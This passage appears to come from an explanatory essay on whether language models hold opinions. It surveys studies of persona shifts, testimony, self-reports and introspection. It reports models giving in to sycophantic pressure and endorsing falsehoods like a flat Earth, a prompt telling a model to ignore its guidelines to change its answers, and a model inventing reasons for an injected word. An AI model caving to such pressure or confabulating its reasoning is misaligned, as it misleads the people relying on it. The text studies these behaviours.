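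None of the 20 attempts included evidence about the claim. In some, the user appealed to friendship, for example by getting the model to agree that friends trust each other and then asking it to trust the user about Barcelona. In others, the user argued that a model has only statistical patterns from its training text and can't be sure of anything. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment, but not if it only sounded less confident.

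Every model gave in on at least one claim. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. After a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, it agreed and wrote, "The Earth is flat." Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship even when the user threatened to end the conversation. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held out on all five claims. In the later version, the newer models also gave in eventually, mostly to sceptical arguments. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence was only statistical, then accepted this as a reason to doubt a particular fact, and finally abandoned that fact.

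The models could have admitted that they had no answer to the argument while still maintaining that the Earth is round, but none did so when it gave in. A philosophy student who can't refute the sceptic normally still believes that she has hands. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as a contested claim, which they kept only as long as they had a rebuttal. However, the researchers didn't put any people through the same 20 turns, so the expectation that people would respond differently is untested.

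The results also don't show how often the models gave in. Each model had five conversations about each claim, and the study counted it as giving in if it did so in any of them. A model with only a 20% chance of giving in during each conversation would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing so at least once. So although the study is good evidence that these models can be talked out of nearly anything, it is weak evidence that they usually would be.

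It is also unclear whether a model that gives in has lost a belief, since people sometimes say "Fine, you're right" just to end an argument. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model explicitly framed as hypothetical or as going along with the user, but a model could be going along with the user without saying so. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world in which the sun circles overhead like a lamp, as we would expect whether it had changed its belief or was telling a story. To distinguish the two, we could ask the model straight afterwards to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago and see which shape of the Earth it used.

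### Whose opinion it would be

If a conversation contains "The Earth is a sphere" and, an hour later, "The Earth is flat", one speaker may have changed their mind, or the two sentences may come from different speakers.

The base model is the least likely to hold either opinion, because it will continue a pamphlet by either side. Its answers to Santurkar's questions are better understood as a rough summary of the opinions of the people whose writing it learned from. Chalmers also rejects the post-trained model as the entity we talk to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of his reasons is that a model's behavior varies too much between conversations for it to have one coherent set of views.

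Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of steps in a conversation, each of which takes over the memory of the one before. A thread differs from Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance when a service switches models mid-conversation. Suppose a user asks an assistant what it thinks of a novel, and the service sends her next question to a smaller model. In Chalmers's view, she is still talking to the same entity because the smaller model has received the transcript, while Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind has replaced the first.

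They base this on how the network uses earlier text. At each token it stores intermediate results, which can include plans, and uses them to produce later tokens. In one example, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its internal activity already represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". Similarly, the smaller model would receive the sentence about the novel but none of the internal states that had led to it. But when the same model moves to a different server, it can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the transcript.

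Congdon doubts that threads are real units. He expects that a program could alternate between two companies' models at every token and still produce a coherent reply. If so, the coherence of a conversation is not evidence that a single entity produced it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts only as long as it takes to produce a single token, which is far too short to hold an opinion.

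Personas add another complication. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think that a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their conversations with a model. Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of change in persona by gradually asking a model to concentrate on its own experience. As claims of consciousness began to appear in its output, its internal activity moved steadily away from the pattern typical of the helpful assistant. When the researchers limited this movement, the claims disappeared.

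Beckmann and Butlin then took an Aura conversation with Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored results for the model's own turns slightly towards the assistant, without changing the text. They asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited version's answer was "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version's was "language model" every time. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists through these stored results as well as the text.

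Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only while one persona is active in one conversation, so the assistant and Aura would be different minds even if they shared a transcript. On the model-persona view, every appearance of Aura in the same model, across conversations, belongs to one mind. An obvious objection to both views is that people survive changes of character. After an iron rod went through Phineas Gage's brain in 1848, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we still think of him as one man whose personality changed. He also kept his memories, just as a new persona can draw on what the network stored under the old one.

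The choice between these views affects how we describe the flat-Earth conversations. If the virtual instance holds the opinions, it changed its mind. If the instance-persona holds them, the appeals to intimacy may have brought out a different persona, which expressed the opposite opinion while the assistant kept its own. Sokol and colleagues recorded only what the models wrote, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

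Some evidence suggests that playing a part differs from changing persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that when models play historical figures convincingly, their internal representations of what is true stay largely intact. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that an internal signal for whether a claim is true can depend on the persona. So an assistant that plays a flat-earther on request probably hasn't acquired the opinion, but a deeper change of persona might bring new opinions. Congdon gives this difference less weight because telling a model to act as a villain instantly reverses what it appears to believe. He allows for a few preferences that persist throughout a model, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare. These are the best examples of opinions that might belong to more than one conversation.

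### Opinions that form during the reasoning

An instance may also have no opinion until it has written out its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains. One such case was whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they had the model write several separate pieces of reasoning without asking it to settle on a number. They then made copies of the conversation at the end of each piece and asked every copy for a probability, which produced 25 probabilities per case.

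If the model already had a fixed estimate, it wouldn't matter which piece of reasoning a copy had inherited. To measure how much it did matter, Smolin and Wilder used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance

Suppose the average probabilities for different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers of copies with the same reasoning also have a standard deviation of 10 points around their average. Both variances are 100, so the ICC is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. Smolin and Wilder found an ICC of about 0.5, which means that roughly half the variation in the probabilities for the same case depended on what the model had already written, and the rest arose afterwards.

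Different instances still had a lot in common. Answers given after one piece of reasoning could help predict decisions made after another, though they usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. If the model tells one user that the player is 70% likely to be the werewolf and tells another 40%, neither answer necessarily misreports the model's opinion, because the model may not have a single estimate.

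This result fits Dennett's picture of opinions well, since people also make up their minds by putting things into words. But it could also arise because a text that says "he accused two innocent players" makes a high probability a more natural continuation, whether or not the instance has formed any view about the player. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could remove the reasoning after the instance answers and check whether its later decisions still follow the answer.

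### Holding a speaker to its words

The holder of an opinion has to answer for it, and this may be the hardest condition for a language model to meet. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that when we read what someone has written, we are mainly interested in the thinking that produced it. People who assert something put their reputation at risk. We keep track of who is usually right about what, we ask follow-up questions, and if two witnesses contradict each other, we can bring them together. TsviBT thinks none of this is possible with a model's text, because nobody behind it will keep thinking about the question or can be held to an answer.

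Several readers objected that this goes too far. One pointed out that a model given a hard scientific problem will run code, look things up and correct itself, which looks like investigating. TsviBT replied that this isn't the kind of investigation that produces new concepts. That reply has become harder to defend since the mathematical discoveries of 2026, but those discoveries don't show that anyone remains responsible for a model's claim after the conversation ends.

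Another reader drew a more useful distinction, between text that anyone can check and text whose value depends on someone having witnessed what it describes. If a language model turned out to have written both a post giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture and a post collecting Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. Most model output falls between these extremes, such as the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which we could check but usually don't.

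Some philosophers think we can learn from a model's statements even if it can't assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an employee announces that a flight has moved to another gate, she makes an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement, passengers learn the same thing from it. An assertion may require a speaker's intention, but that intention may make no difference to how passengers gain knowledge. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call such machine output quasi-testimony because, as *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains, it feels like testimony to the user and we expect it to be true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe from which we can still learn about the world.

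Passengers can rely on an airport loudspeaker because the airport is responsible for its announcements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal likewise ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline was responsible for the chatbot's statement, although nobody there had written it or held the opinion it expressed. This responsibility gives people a reason to trust a statement, but it doesn't make the statement the chatbot's own commitment.

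A different proposal is to replace the speaker's reputation with something readers can inspect. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) suggests that in high-stakes areas such as health and law, an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". This would make its statements more like the 2,000-digit number. Whether the system had an opinion would also matter less, since readers would rely on the certificate.

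### What a model says about itself

Assistants often say "I don't have personal opinions" when someone asks about politics, but this statement alone doesn't show that they have none. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions that a statement must meet to count as evidence of the speaker's own states. The reference condition is that "I" refers to the system that produces the statement. The causation condition is that the state described helps produce the statement. A recording of someone saying "It's raining" fails the causation condition, because today's weather doesn't affect the recorded words.

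Šekrst studied small models whose developers had published their training data. The sentence "I don't have personal opinions" never occurs in the Pile, the 383-billion-token collection used to train one of the models, and occurs about 0.04 times per billion tokens in a newer collection. In the sample dialogues used to turn the other model, OLMo 2, into an assistant, it occurs about 224 times per billion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as often as in the newer collection. Because people chose what went into those dialogues, the sentence is good evidence of what the developers wanted an assistant to say about opinions, but very weak evidence of whether the assistant has any.

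The finished assistant's other statements about itself changed with the request. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park, so "I" clearly didn't refer to a language model. Removing the hidden markers that introduce the assistant's turn reduced the share of replies with first-person statements about being an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

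Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion weights, so larger assistants may give steadier answers. Šekrst also accepts that an internal state may contribute to a sentence even when the sentence can be traced to the training data. People also learn to say "I'm in pain" from others, but we have independent evidence that their reports vary with the injury. Nobody has shown anything similar for a model's reports of experience.

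Researchers can meet the causation condition for simpler states by creating those states themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a familiar concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. According to Šekrst, the best models identified the concept about 20% of the time in favourable conditions, and they almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. When a model did identify the concept, the inserted state must have influenced its report, since nothing in the text mentioned the concept. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activity, it more often answered that it had meant the word, and gave a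 made-up reason.

A model may not need this ability to report a belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks whether you believe there will be another world war, you think about world politics, not your own mind. A model could likewise answer "Do you think Madrid is the capital of Spain?" correctly by working out whether Madrid is the capital. Explaining why it holds an opinion is harder, because the model has to report how it formed that opinion. The split-brain patient P.S. gave a sensible reason for choosing the shovel, but his reason left out the snow scene that had prompted the choice.
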